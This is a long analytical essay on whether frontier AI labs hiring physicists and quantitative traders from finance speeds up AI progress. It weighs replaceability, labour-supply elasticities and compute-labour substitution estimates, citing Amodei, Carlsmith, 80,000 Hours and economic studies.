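80,000 Hours suggested that the stock of compute could grow independently of technical progress. Ellen's main objection to this is that manufacturers build more chips because labs order them, so chip production should slow if the labs do. 80,000 Hours itself observes that Sam Altman undermined OpenAI's use of the argument about growing compute by pursuing large ventures to produce more of it. Ellen's objection is strong if most demand comes from frontier labs, but chips already on order will still arrive, and other buyers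 may keep factories busy.

It also means the reply works better for some recruits than others. A quant who finds a better use for chips her lab already owns reduces the stock of unused chips. If the lab orders more chips for her experiments, she may increase that stock instead.

Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, raises a different objection in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argues that using up unexploited potential is the same as discovering new capabilities, and that nobody has a theory for predicting which capabilities are safe. It also warns that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher excused their own in this way.

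Conjecture also argued that a slight increase in progress now could bring catastrophe significantly closer, because progress is roughly exponential for a time. Commenters pointed out that this does not follow. If capability doubles every year, doubling it overnight brings every later milestone forward by one year, and raising it by 1% brings each one forward by about five days, however far off it is. A 1% gain would save more days if made early than if made late if the growth rate itself keeps rising, but one recruit would still have to do a great deal of work to raise the whole field's capability by 1%.

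The case for speeding up AI progress early is also weaker when less time is left. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano said AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, the especially valuable period that earlier acceleration was supposed to lengthen has already begun, and a recruit who speeds up research now shortens it.

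A pause could still leave a large stock of unused compute that the labs could use when it ended. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, he wants the labs to resume as slowly as they can without losing to China. Rules like these could stop a lab from using all its spare chips at once. A physicist who stays in trading slows the research a little but does nothing to bring about such rules.

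## The case that such hires do little harm or do good

Defenders of the labs' recruiting often make two arguments without separating them. The first is that AI has thousands of researchers and hundreds of billions of dollars behind it, so the field will move at much the same speed whether or not one lab hires a few more physicists. The second is that some labs are more careful than others, and the world is safer if a careful lab has the best people.

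It is hard to argue both that a few physicists are too few to speed up AI and that they could put the careful lab in front, because a group too small to do the first is probably too small to do the second. Anyone who uses both arguments has to show that hires affect which lab leads much more than they affect how fast the whole field moves. This could be true, because the leading labs are only months apart, but the size of the field is not evidence for it.

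### A small share of a large field

Altman was recruiting when he addressed traders in 2025. McMurray reports that he encouraged those with "existential dread" to come to an OpenAI party, which doesn't show what he thinks such hiring does to the pace of AI. Amodei did address that in August 2023, when Patel asked him in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* about physicists who would otherwise have gone into finance. He conceded that Anthropic was bidding things up, but said that it had not drawn in people who "had no interest previously". He said the effect was "all part of the calculus" for anyone who believes they need to build frontier models, not that it was negligible.

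Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked about Anthropic's part in the industry's growth. Amodei replied that the downsides were "not zero", but that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023, the months after ChatGPT came out. He thought Google's reaction might matter ten times more than anything else.

He also thought that money was driving most of the acceleration, and expected spending on the largest models to grow about a hundredfold. One physicist's arrival adds very little by comparison. But in the same answer he said that algorithms were improving because so many people were working on them, and a physicist who joins a lab adds to that number.

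The field has grown a lot since then. In 2023 Amodei compared Anthropic's security with that of other companies of 150 people, which suggests Anthropic was about that size. He guessed that 30 or 40 of its staff were physicists, which would be 20% to 27% of the company. By November 2026, according to McMurray, Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. Hiring one more physicist would have increased its staff by about 0.7% in 2023, but by only about 0.02% now.

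eFinancialCareers (2026) gives a rough figure for arrivals from finance. LinkedIn profiles suggest that more than 150 people from hedge funds and trading firms joined Anthropic or OpenAI within a year. That is about as many people as worked at Anthropic when Patel interviewed Amodei, but less than 2% of the 9,000 or more whom the two companies now employ. The figure does not separate researchers from other staff, and it leaves out new graduates who turned down a trading firm.

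A small percentage can still matter. If the rate of progress were proportional to the number of staff, a workforce 2% larger would reach a milestone a year away about a week sooner. This assumption overstates the effect, because chips also limit progress. Each hire's share has shrunk only because the labs have grown, and that growth is part of what worries people.

Amodei's position has also changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares this research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying. If so, speeding up AI by a few days did little harm when he answered Patel but would do more now. He also can no longer say that other companies set the pace,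 since he acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Why a careful lab might need to be strong

Amodei justifies staying at the frontier by what he calls a Race to the Top. He argues that a lab that builds carefully and still succeeds commercially can lead its competitors to build more carefully too. They can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to match its good practices if they want the same staff. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

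He describes hiring in the most detail. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that some candidates may praise a practice only to show that they fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

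The physicist with two offers would do little to help in this way, because she would be explaining Anthropic's safety practices to a trading firm, which has no frontier model to apply them to. A recruit from finance pressures a careless lab only if that lab also made her an offer.

Another argument for strengthening a careful lab is that it might build the most powerful systems first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful lab moves quickly and a 60% chance if any other lab does, so the careful lab would be wrong to drop out alone. By the same reasoning, a hire who raised the careful lab's chance of being first by one in 10,000 would raise the chance of a good outcome by two in 100,000.

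But the hire may also speed up the field. If an extra year of preparation would raise the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points, bringing the critical moment forward by more than about an hour and three-quarters would outweigh her benefit. All these numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, the benefit depends on how much safer the careful lab is than its rivals.

Some critics think having a careful lab in front makes only a small difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks great if AI safety mainly requires excellent operations and people who care, but the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. If the chance of a good outcome were 12% with the careful lab in front and 10% otherwise, the same hire would do a tenth as much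 good. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed and does not expect the labs' plans to use AI in safety research to change that.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to race to the top, and so encourages other labs to do both. Amodei concedes that a lab can set an example without being in first place, though a weaker one. That makes it less important for Anthropic to hire more people to train larger models. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a lab without the most advanced models would probably learn too slowly for its safety research to be worth much. This is a reason to stay near the front, but it doesn't show that the lab has to be ahead.

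### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. His reasons, given in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), are much more guarded than Amodei's.

Carlsmith starts with Anthropic as a whole. Frontier labs are unusually well placed to do useful things such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, publishing safety research and supporting good regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and that their value outweighs the harm the company does by intensifying the race and speeding up AI. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that this comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would do instead.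 He is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

However, Carlsmith does not think his decision depends on that judgement. Someone who joins an organisation will usually strengthen whatever it already does, so a job at a harmful organisation will usually do harm, but one person's work can have the opposite effect. He knows people concerned about safety who work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. He mostly sets aside the moral question of whether good results are enough to justify such a job.

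He thinks advanced AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and says that Anthropic could cause or play an important part in this. He thinks no lab has an adequate plan. He spent much of a year trying to work out a plan, and the most promising one he found was to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem. The only justification he accepts for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will do it anyway. He wants everyone to hold back together until people understand the technology far better, but he does not think Anthropic should currently shut down alone.

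If the physicist takes a safety job, she can use Carlsmith's reasoning, and her work could do good even if Anthropic as a whole does harm. If she trains larger models instead, she strengthens the company's main activity, so she has to rely on the judgement he was least sure of, that Anthropic does more good than harm. Even if it does, adding another capability researcher could make things slightly worse, because the company's safety research and policy work would go on without her.

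Unlike her, Carlsmith also left a job in which he was already studying the risks from AI, so his move helps only to the extent that he does more good at Anthropic than he did before. But if she would otherwise have priced options, nearly all the safety work she does at the lab is a gain.

### Whom a well-meaning employer should hire

An employer that wants to do good can make the same comparison about a candidate. If she would do an amount of good *X* in the job and *Y* elsewhere, hiring her adds *X* − *Y*. One writer applied this to charities, using the example of GiveWell, which evaluates charities and hires some analysts who might otherwise become consultants. Hiring those analysts adds more than hiring equally able people who would have found another way to do a lot of good.

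Suppose a lab has one safety post and two candidates. A trader would do eight units of safety work a year in the post and none at her trading firm. A safety researcher would do ten units at the lab, but already does seven at a non-profit. Hiring the trader yields fifteen units in total, her eight and his seven, while hiring the researcher yields ten. He would be the better choice only if he did more than fifteen units at the lab, which is possible because a lab can give him compute and unreleased models that the non-profit doesn't have.

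Recruiting from finance would also ease one of Carlsmith's worries, that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He thinks this could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. A trader who joins a safety team takes nobody away from the non-profits and government bodies that check the labs' work.

However, managers can't easily tell whether someone has done safety research well. Someone who replied to the argument about charities pointed out that an analyst with little interest in the cause might keep quiet about a fact that made three months of her work irrelevant. A safety researcher who cared mainly about her shares could do the same with a test result. Amodei's reported concern about newcomers who join for the money suggests this may be a problem with recruits from well-paid trading jobs. In another reply, someone suggested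 hiring a mixture of people, with enough who care about the cause to set the culture.

For capability roles, the same arithmetic is a reason not to hire from finance. Suppose Anthropic wants someone to train larger models and is choosing between a trader and an OpenAI researcher. The trader would do eight units of capability work, while the researcher would do ten at Anthropic and already does nine at OpenAI. Hiring the trader gives the field seventeen units, while hiring the researcher gives it ten if OpenAI leaves his post empty. An employer that thought AI was advancing too fast should therefore prefer the researcher. But if OpenAI replaces him with a trader who also does eight units, the total becomes eighteen, so hiring the researcher does not slow capability work.

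The aim of strengthening a careful lab supports the same conclusion. Hiring from a careless rival strengthens the careful lab and weakens the rival, at least until the rival finds a replacement, while hiring from a trading firm only strengthens the careful lab. An employer that accepted both arguments would hire safety staff from finance and capability staff from its rivals. Anthropic did not make this distinction in its pitch to quants, which mentioned "safer and more capable" systems together.

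Hiring traders for safety roles also does less good if the labs already have more suitable applicants than jobs. A researcher about to join a lab's safety team wrote that many more people wanted these jobs than the labs could hire, and that it was unclear how much worse the next-best candidate would be. If the applicants who are turned away can't find useful work elsewhere, the trader replaces someone who would have done similar research.

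### Will a careful lab stay careful?

A lab that starts with good intentions may abandon them when acting on them would set it back. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to delay AI development that might be dangerous. A February 2026 news story carried by ArcaMax reports that the company changed the policy and would no longer delay if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic explained that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. The exception applies in a close race, when delaying would hurt the company most.

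The change can also serve as an argument for making Anthropic stronger, because the company still promises to delay if it has a significant lead. But rivals months behind would be trying to close that lead, and a few more capability researchers would be more likely to speed up the race than to end it.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic the same month. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he said the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". One resignation is limited evidence about a large company, but Sharma's job was to resist that pressure.

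In November, though, Anthropic did more than its revised policy seemed to require. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay in such a close race. He said no incident had prompted it, and its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Outside evaluators may be able to find out, since Anthropic has promised them access like that of employees.

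Anthropic also has a formal safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei told Patel that its members, experts in fields such as AI alignment and national security, would gradually gain the power to appoint most of the company's board. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026. Such a board could decide to give up profits for safety, but Amodei said there were legal limits on how far it could go against shareholders' interests. Carlsmith is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

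### Will recruits keep their own judgement?

The researcher who was about to join a safety team expected people who join a lab to drift towards their colleagues' views of AI, perhaps without noticing, and thought that the typical person at a frontier lab was probably less frightened of future systems than many people in AI safety. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously. He had published his main views before he joined and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with him, but he did not want to rule out learning from his new colleagues.

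Pay could influence them too, because staff who own shares lose money if the company decides to stop. In a discussion of Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee said that owning shares did not affect their decisions much. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk, but thought the shares had a tiny effect compared with social pressures and the appeal of a secure, respected job. Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now, partly because he could donate some of the money.

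Some staff keep their own judgement. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention after his announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Carlsmith had named Hubinger among the people doing good by working at Anthropic. But these cases don't show how common such independence is, because resignations and public disagreements make the news and an employee's gradual loss of concern does not.

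Carlsmith had spent years writing about AI risk and could compare his new colleagues' views with his own, but a recruit from finance may have no settled view for colleagues to change. The commenter who offered the 80% and 60% figures had the impression that many people at Anthropic put the chance of disaster at around 15 to 25%. If that is right, moving towards her colleagues' opinion could make a former trader more worried about AI, although she would be learning about the risk from people whose shares are worth more if the company succeeds.

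## Whether the work would have been done anyway

So many people apply to frontier labs that if the physicist turned down her offer, someone else would probably get the job. According to the replaceability argument, her choice therefore makes little difference, even if the work is harmful. 80,000 Hours thinks this argument is weak and gives three replies in its guide to working at these companies. First, an offer is evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. Second, high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so one more person means more work gets done. Third, the effect of replacement is usually too hard to model to count for much in her decision.

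The reply about quality doesn't show how much better the recruit is than the person the lab would otherwise have hired. Interviews are imperfect, and a lab with many applicants may have a runner-up who is nearly as good. The critic who advises every engineer against joining a lab concedes that a recruit may well be no better than the runner-up, but would not want humanity's future to depend on that assumption.

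High pay is weaker evidence than it looks that few people could do the work. A lab that wants quants has to compete with what trading firms pay them, so pay would be high even if there were a thousand equally good candidates, as long as each had a similarly high offer from finance.

Ignoring replacement because it is hard to model means assuming that nobody else would have done the work. Kuhn made a similar case for discounting replacement in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, arguing that hiring is opaque because applicants don't know what others earn and firms can't easily judge applicants. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that when the details are unclear, the best guess is still the outcome of ordinary supply and demand.

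In a 2015 article, 80,000 Hours also replies on moral grounds that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so anyway. This matters for what the physicist should do, but not for how fast AI advances. The article also suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her.

### One more willing worker

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* sets out the standard model, in which many employers compete for many workers of similar skill. When pay rises by 1%, the number of people willing to do the work rises by *s*% and the number of posts employers want to fill falls by *d*%, where *s* is the elasticity of labour supply and *d* is the elasticity of demand.

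Suppose AI has 10,000 researchers, with *d* = 1 and *s* = 0.5. If pay fell by 1%, employers would want 100 more researchers, and 50 researchers would leave for other work. Now the physicist becomes willing to work in AI. At current pay there is one more researcher than there are posts, so pay falls until the surplus disappears. A 1% fall would absorb a surplus of 150 researchers, so a surplus of one needs only a 150th of that fall. Employers then create 100/150 of a post and 50/150 of a researcher leaves, so the field grows by two-thirds of a researcher.

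For any values of *d* and *s*, a fall in pay closes the gap partly by creating posts and partly by driving people away, in the ratio *d* to *s*. Only the new posts add to employment, so one more willing worker raises it by *d*/(*d* + *s*). If *d* is 1 and *s* is 3, a fall in pay drives away three people for every post it creates, so the physicist raises employment by only a quarter of a post.

The figures of a quarter of a post and a 150th of 1% fall in pay are averages. One more applicant usually changes nothing, but occasionally leads an employer to expand. If 1,000 extra applicants would lead employers to create 250 posts, each applicant creates a quarter of a post on average.

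### One more post

A lab's decision to hire has a different effect from the physicist's decision to apply. If a lab wants one more researcher and everyone willing to do the work at the current rate already has a post, pay has to rise. With *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, a 1% rise would bring 50 people into the field and lead employers to give up 100 posts. Filling the one extra post again takes 1/150 of that rise, which brings in a third of a new researcher. The other two-thirds come from posts that other employers give up.

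One more post therefore raises total employment by *s*/(*d* + *s*). With *s* = 3, a 1% rise in pay brings in 300 people and removes 100 posts, so the lab's new post adds three-quarters of a researcher to the field.

| With *d* = 1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers added by one more willing worker | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Researchers added by one more post | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Rise in pay if employers want 10% more researchers | 6.7% | 2.5% |

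People who worry about recruiting from finance often say that it both bids up pay and enlarges the field. A new position can do both, but more of one effect means less of the other. It mostly adds researchers, with little effect on pay, if many quants can do the work, but if few outsiders can, it mostly raises pay and draws staff from rivals.

The two fractions always add up to one, so anything that reduces the physicist's responsibility increases the lab's. If plenty of others would have taken her place, then *s* is high, and the lab enlarged the field by opening the post. If the lab's hiring only moved people around within the field, then *s* is low, and a physicist who could have stayed out of AI makes a large difference by joining.

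A lab can also create a post and persuade someone to want it who would never have considered AI. This adds both a post and a willing worker, so pay doesn't change, nobody else moves, and the field grows by one person whatever the values of *s* and *d*. Amodei's claim that Anthropic had not drawn in people with no previous interest in AI therefore affects the estimate. If it is true, the company's hiring added only *s*/(*d* + *s*) of a person per post. A rooftop party that gives quants the idea of working in AI would bring the figure closer to one.

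In the model, if 1,000 physicists who would have joined labs refused on moral grounds, the field would shrink by about 670 people with *s* = 0.5, but by only 250 with *s* = 3. Higher pay attracts people to replace those who refuse, and MacAskill observes that controversial careers often pay more because fewer people want them.

### How labs decide how many people to hire

Both examples assume that *d* is 1, but labs may hire differently. Kuhn reports that Jane Street hires as many qualified people as it can find. In the model, *d* is infinite for such a firm, so each qualified person who joins increases its total staff by one. The same would be true of a lab with the talent shortage that 80,000 Hours describes.

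Christiano doubted that even a firm like this has an infinite *d*, because something must determine how good an applicant has to be. As more people enter finance, each new trader makes less profit, so firms should slowly raise their standards, and lower them as people leave. If its teams fill up, a lab might likewise reject someone next year whom it would have hired this year.

At the other extreme, an employer may have a fixed number of places. 80,000 Hours gives the example of training posts for British doctors and barristers, where one more applicant adds nobody to the profession. If a lab's budget or supply of chips allowed it exactly 50 new researchers this year, the physicist would take a place from somebody else, and *d* would be zero. In the same article, 80,000 Hours expects *d* to be low in industries that depend mainly on skilled people, because firms there can't easily replace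 them with anything else. AI labs may be different, because they can spend money on compute instead.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, also commenting on Kuhn's post, estimated the effect of one more worker in an ordinary job market at between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. That range includes both of the examples above, but it rules out treating her as either perfectly replaceable or irreplaceable.

### Differences in quality

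The model assumes that all workers are equally good. Suppose instead that the physicist does ten units of research a year, while people who would enter or leave the field over a small change in pay do eight. With *s* = 0.5, her arrival drives out a third of one such worker, so the field gains about 7.3 units. With *s* = 3, it drives out three-quarters of one, so the field gains four. If we compared her only with the lab's runner-up, and he also did eight units, we would put the gain at two.

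That comparison gives too low a figure because it leaves out any other AI work the runner-up finds. The model accounts for this by estimating how often employers create an extra position.

A new post can also have less effect if the outsiders who respond to higher pay are much worse at the work than those already there. In that case, *s* might be 3 when we count people but much lower when we count research. Labs that hire physicists and traders without machine-learning experience evidently don't think the difference in quality is large.

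### How much the supply of scientists responds to pay

Most of the evidence on *s* comes from studies of public spending on research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explained the problem with such spending. If scientists are the only cost, spending equals the number of scientists multiplied by their average pay. A subsidy makes every firm want more scientists, but if the total number is fixed, the whole subsidy goes into higher pay.

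When the number of researchers isn't fixed, a 1% rise in pay brings *s*% more of them, so the labs' spending on researchers rises by about (1 + *s*)%. Higher pay would account for about 1/(1 + *s*) of the extra spending, which is two-thirds if *s* = 0.5 and a quarter if *s* = 3.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this using US wage data for scientific staff from the Current Population Survey. Federal research spending raised their wages significantly, above all in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* notes that, in the study, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same rises. This makes it less likely that pay was simply rising for all technical staff.

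Goolsbee concluded that the supply of research workers is quite inelastic, so subsidies raise their wages, and the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high as a result. At least half of the estimated effect remains after that correction. The higher wages also raised costs for firms that received no subsidy, which crowded out some of their research. An AI lab's spending could do the same to universities, safety organisations and rival labs.

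*Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) found a smaller but lasting effect on pay in the Netherlands. It followed firms from 1997 to 2004, as the Dutch government changed the share of their research wages it would cover. A 10% increase in that share raised research pay by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. If many new researchers had entered the field, the long-run effect should have been smaller than the short-run effect. But the study measures how firms share a tax break with their staff, and workers can bargain for part of it even where replacements are plentiful.

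*Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr, 2026) estimates an elasticity directly, though only for single companies. Lehr combined the accounts of US-listed companies with their patent records to estimate how many inventors each employed and what it paid them. A company that becomes more popular can attract inventors without paying more, which would hide the effect of pay, so Lehr used stock-market returns to identify when companies wanted to hire more people. On average, companies had to raise pay by 0.38% to employ 1% more inventors, so a company that cut pay by 10% would lose about 26% of its inventors.

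For companies with large research staffs, the required pay rise was 0.67%, an elasticity of about 1.5. For smaller ones it was close to zero, so they could hire as many inventors as they wanted at the going rate. A frontier lab is more like the large companies. But some of the inventors a company attracts with higher pay come from its competitors and add nothing to the field, so *s* for a whole field of such inventors should be below 1.5. If *d* is 1, a new post would then add at most 0.6 of a researcher.

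Studies of other occupations give little reason to trust any single figure. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how the supply of nurses to individual hospitals responds to pay. One estimated an elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other 0.1.

Technology companies have sometimes acted as though they were competing for a fixed number of people. Lehr notes that in 2010 the US Department of Justice took action against Apple, Adobe, Intel and Google for agreeing not to poach each other's staff. Such an agreement saves little money if a company can find equally good people elsewhere. *Defensive Hiring* describes another response to scarcity: established firms recruit researchers partly to raise wage costs for potential competitors. This works best when *s* is low. If frontier labs do it, some of their hires slow down start-ups without adding much to the labs' own research.

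### Why AI labs may be different

Goolsbee's result is consistent with the labs' success in recruiting because the two concern different groups of people. The number of people who are strong in mathematics and write good code can't grow quickly, whatever anyone pays. But the number willing to work at a frontier lab can grow quickly, because the labs employ only a small part of that group and can draw on finance, physics and the rest of the technology industry. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about banking and consultancy, where skills transfer easily and one more worker probably adds less than half a job.

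The labs' growth allows a very rough check on the elasticity. Anthropic had about 150 staff and OpenAI about 1,000 in 2023. Together they now have at least 9,000, so their combined workforce has doubled about three times. If pay for comparable people doubled once over the same period, the elasticity the two companies faced would be about 3. If pay doubled twice, it would be 1.5.

Both figures are probably too high for the field as a whole. Nearly half of OpenAI's recent hires came from four large technology companies, some of which build frontier models themselves. The work also became more attractive after ChatGPT, regardless of pay, so money did not cause all of the growth. And the totals include salespeople and recruiters, who are easier to find than researchers.

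The availability of quants is a further reason to expect *s* to differ between jobs. A lab that wants someone to make training code run faster can recruit from every high-frequency trading firm, so *s* may be high. If it wants someone who has already led the training of a frontier model, it can recruit only from a few rivals, and *s* is close to zero. Recruiting for the first job mostly adds people to the field, while recruiting for the second mostly raises pay.

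### The first year and the next ten

Supply usually responds more over time, because people need years to train. Romer thought American universities made the delay worse by telling students too little about pay. His assistant began applications to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and Romer reports that none supplied the distribution of their graduates' salaries, even when asked. Seven of ten business schools included it in their application packs. A student choosing a doctorate in 2026 can easily find out what AI researchers earn, so supply may now respond faster.

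People can also move into research from other jobs without getting another degree. Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, call this reallocation and distinguish it from training. The only evidence they know of on how federal funding changes the total number of American researchers is a 2026 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. In that study, the number of researchers rises after funding increases, peaks in about the fifth year and returns to its old path by about the tenth. New doctorates in science and engineering hardly change until about the sixth year and peak around the tenth.

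The eventual fall doesn't show that the newcomers lost interest, because research spending in the same study also falls after about ten years. The timing of the rise is more informative for AI, because the early increase came before the extra doctorates and so must have consisted largely of people who already had the skills. Quants are in this group, and a lab can put them to work within months.

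Campbell and colleagues also estimate that each extra dollar of federal research spending outside defence raises other research spending by 25 cents. This conflicts with Goolsbee's finding that public money crowds out private research, though some of the 25 cents could have gone to higher pay for the same scientists.

If dangerous systems are only a year or two away, as Christiano fears, a student who starts a doctorate because of today's salaries will finish too late to affect them. Only the short-run *s* matters in that case, and it depends mostly on people who can switch jobs now. Recruiting from finance is one of the few ways to raise it. If the danger is fifteen years away, universities have time to train more researchers in response to high pay, so it matters less whether a particular quant joined a lab in 2026.

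The physicist's own effect also changes over time. If her lab has unfilled posts, she adds nearly a whole researcher at first, because pay hasn't yet adjusted and nobody has left because of her. Over the following years, the lab becomes slightly less eager to hire because it has her, and her contribution falls towards *d*/(*d* + *s*). If the lab's posts are fixed for the year, she at first displaces the runner-up completely, and her contribution grows as he finds other AI work.

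### The post she leaves in finance

When a quant leaves a trading firm, the firm usually wants a replacement. It may hire from a competitor, which then has a vacancy to fill. The chain continues until some employer leaves a post empty or hires someone who would otherwise have been out of work. Todd (2012) called this the iteration effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* and used it to criticise the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement.

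When an AI lab hires a quant from a trading firm, the job that ends up unfilled may be outside finance. The trading firm might replace the quant with a software engineer, and the engineer's old company might then hire a physicist who would have taken a postdoc. In that case, AI has gained a researcher, a university has lost one, and trading has lost very little.

The effect on the pace of AI depends on whether the chain of replacement hires leads back to an AI lab. Citadel's search for researchers at organisations such as Google DeepMind shows that it can. If 100 quants move to AI labs and trading firms fill ten of the vacancies with researchers from those labs, the labs gain only 90 people until they replace the ten. Some of those replacements may come from finance too.

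The chain can also include people who have never worked in AI but would otherwise have joined it. For example, the runner-up for the physicist's job at the lab may take the trading job she declined. This is most likely among new graduates, who often apply to both industries at once.

If Jane Street hires everyone who is good enough, a departure leaves no vacancy to fill, so the firm becomes slightly smaller and the chain of replacements ends there. On Christiano's view, the firm would eventually lower its standards a little and hire someone it would otherwise have rejected, perhaps another physicist who was going to join a lab.

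Trading firms can also keep the chain from starting by raising pay to retain staff. The more they do this, the fewer quants respond to a given offer from a lab, and the lower *s* becomes. The million-dollar packages that trading firms now offer some new graduates may therefore mean that part of the labs' spending has gone into raising pay in both industries, and that fewer people changed jobs than the size of the offers would suggest.

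## How much one more researcher speeds AI, and what hiring does to demand for compute

Suppose the physicist adds one whole researcher to the field, rather than the fraction that usually remains after the job market adjusts. Her effect on the pace of AI then depends on how much research one more person adds at a lab with a limited number of chips.

### People and compute as inputs

Economists use a production function, a formula that relates the amounts of the inputs to the amount of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research:

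F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is effective research effort. *K* is research compute, which includes compute for experiments but not for training the final model or serving customers. *L* is the researchers' labour. *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily compute counts relative to labour. *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which is the same for every mix of inputs. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use *σ*% more compute per researcher. Doubling both inputs doubles *F*. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

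Compute and labour are substitutes if *σ* is above 1. A lab short of chips can then manage with more people, who choose experiments carefully and try ideas on small models first. If *σ* is below 1, compute and labour are complements, because ideas eventually need testing on a lot of chips. Extra researchers still help, but their value falls quickly as their number grows relative to the chips. When *σ* is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and adds nothing without it.

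A second equation gives the rate at which research effort, *F*, improves the quality of algorithms, *A*. The rate is θ × A^φ × F^λ, where *θ* is a scaling factor and *φ* sets how much harder or easier improvements become to find as the algorithms get better. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for people duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, for example, 1% more effort speeds up improvement by only about 0.5%.

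### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they collected or estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of renting chips and the amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over the decade, and the labs used far more of it per employee. From the strength of that relationship, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

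They then tried a version of the model that replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. If a lab gets a hundred times more compute and its models also become a hundred times larger, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimate of *σ* was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative *σ* is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* near zero would make people and large experiments nearly perfect complements.

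Both results come from the same spending, in which a growing share of the labs' research money went to compute and a shrinking share to pay. If the input is compute, its price was falling, and the labs seem to have switched to it because it was getting cheaper. The price of large experiments, however, was rising faster than pay, so if they are the input, the labs seem to have spent more on them because they couldn't do without them.

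The data aren't good enough to show which of these explanations is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the error were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

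The first estimate is also less secure than its standard error suggests. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently. In the version with large experiments, the estimates ranged from −0.77 to 0.13 across all their checks.

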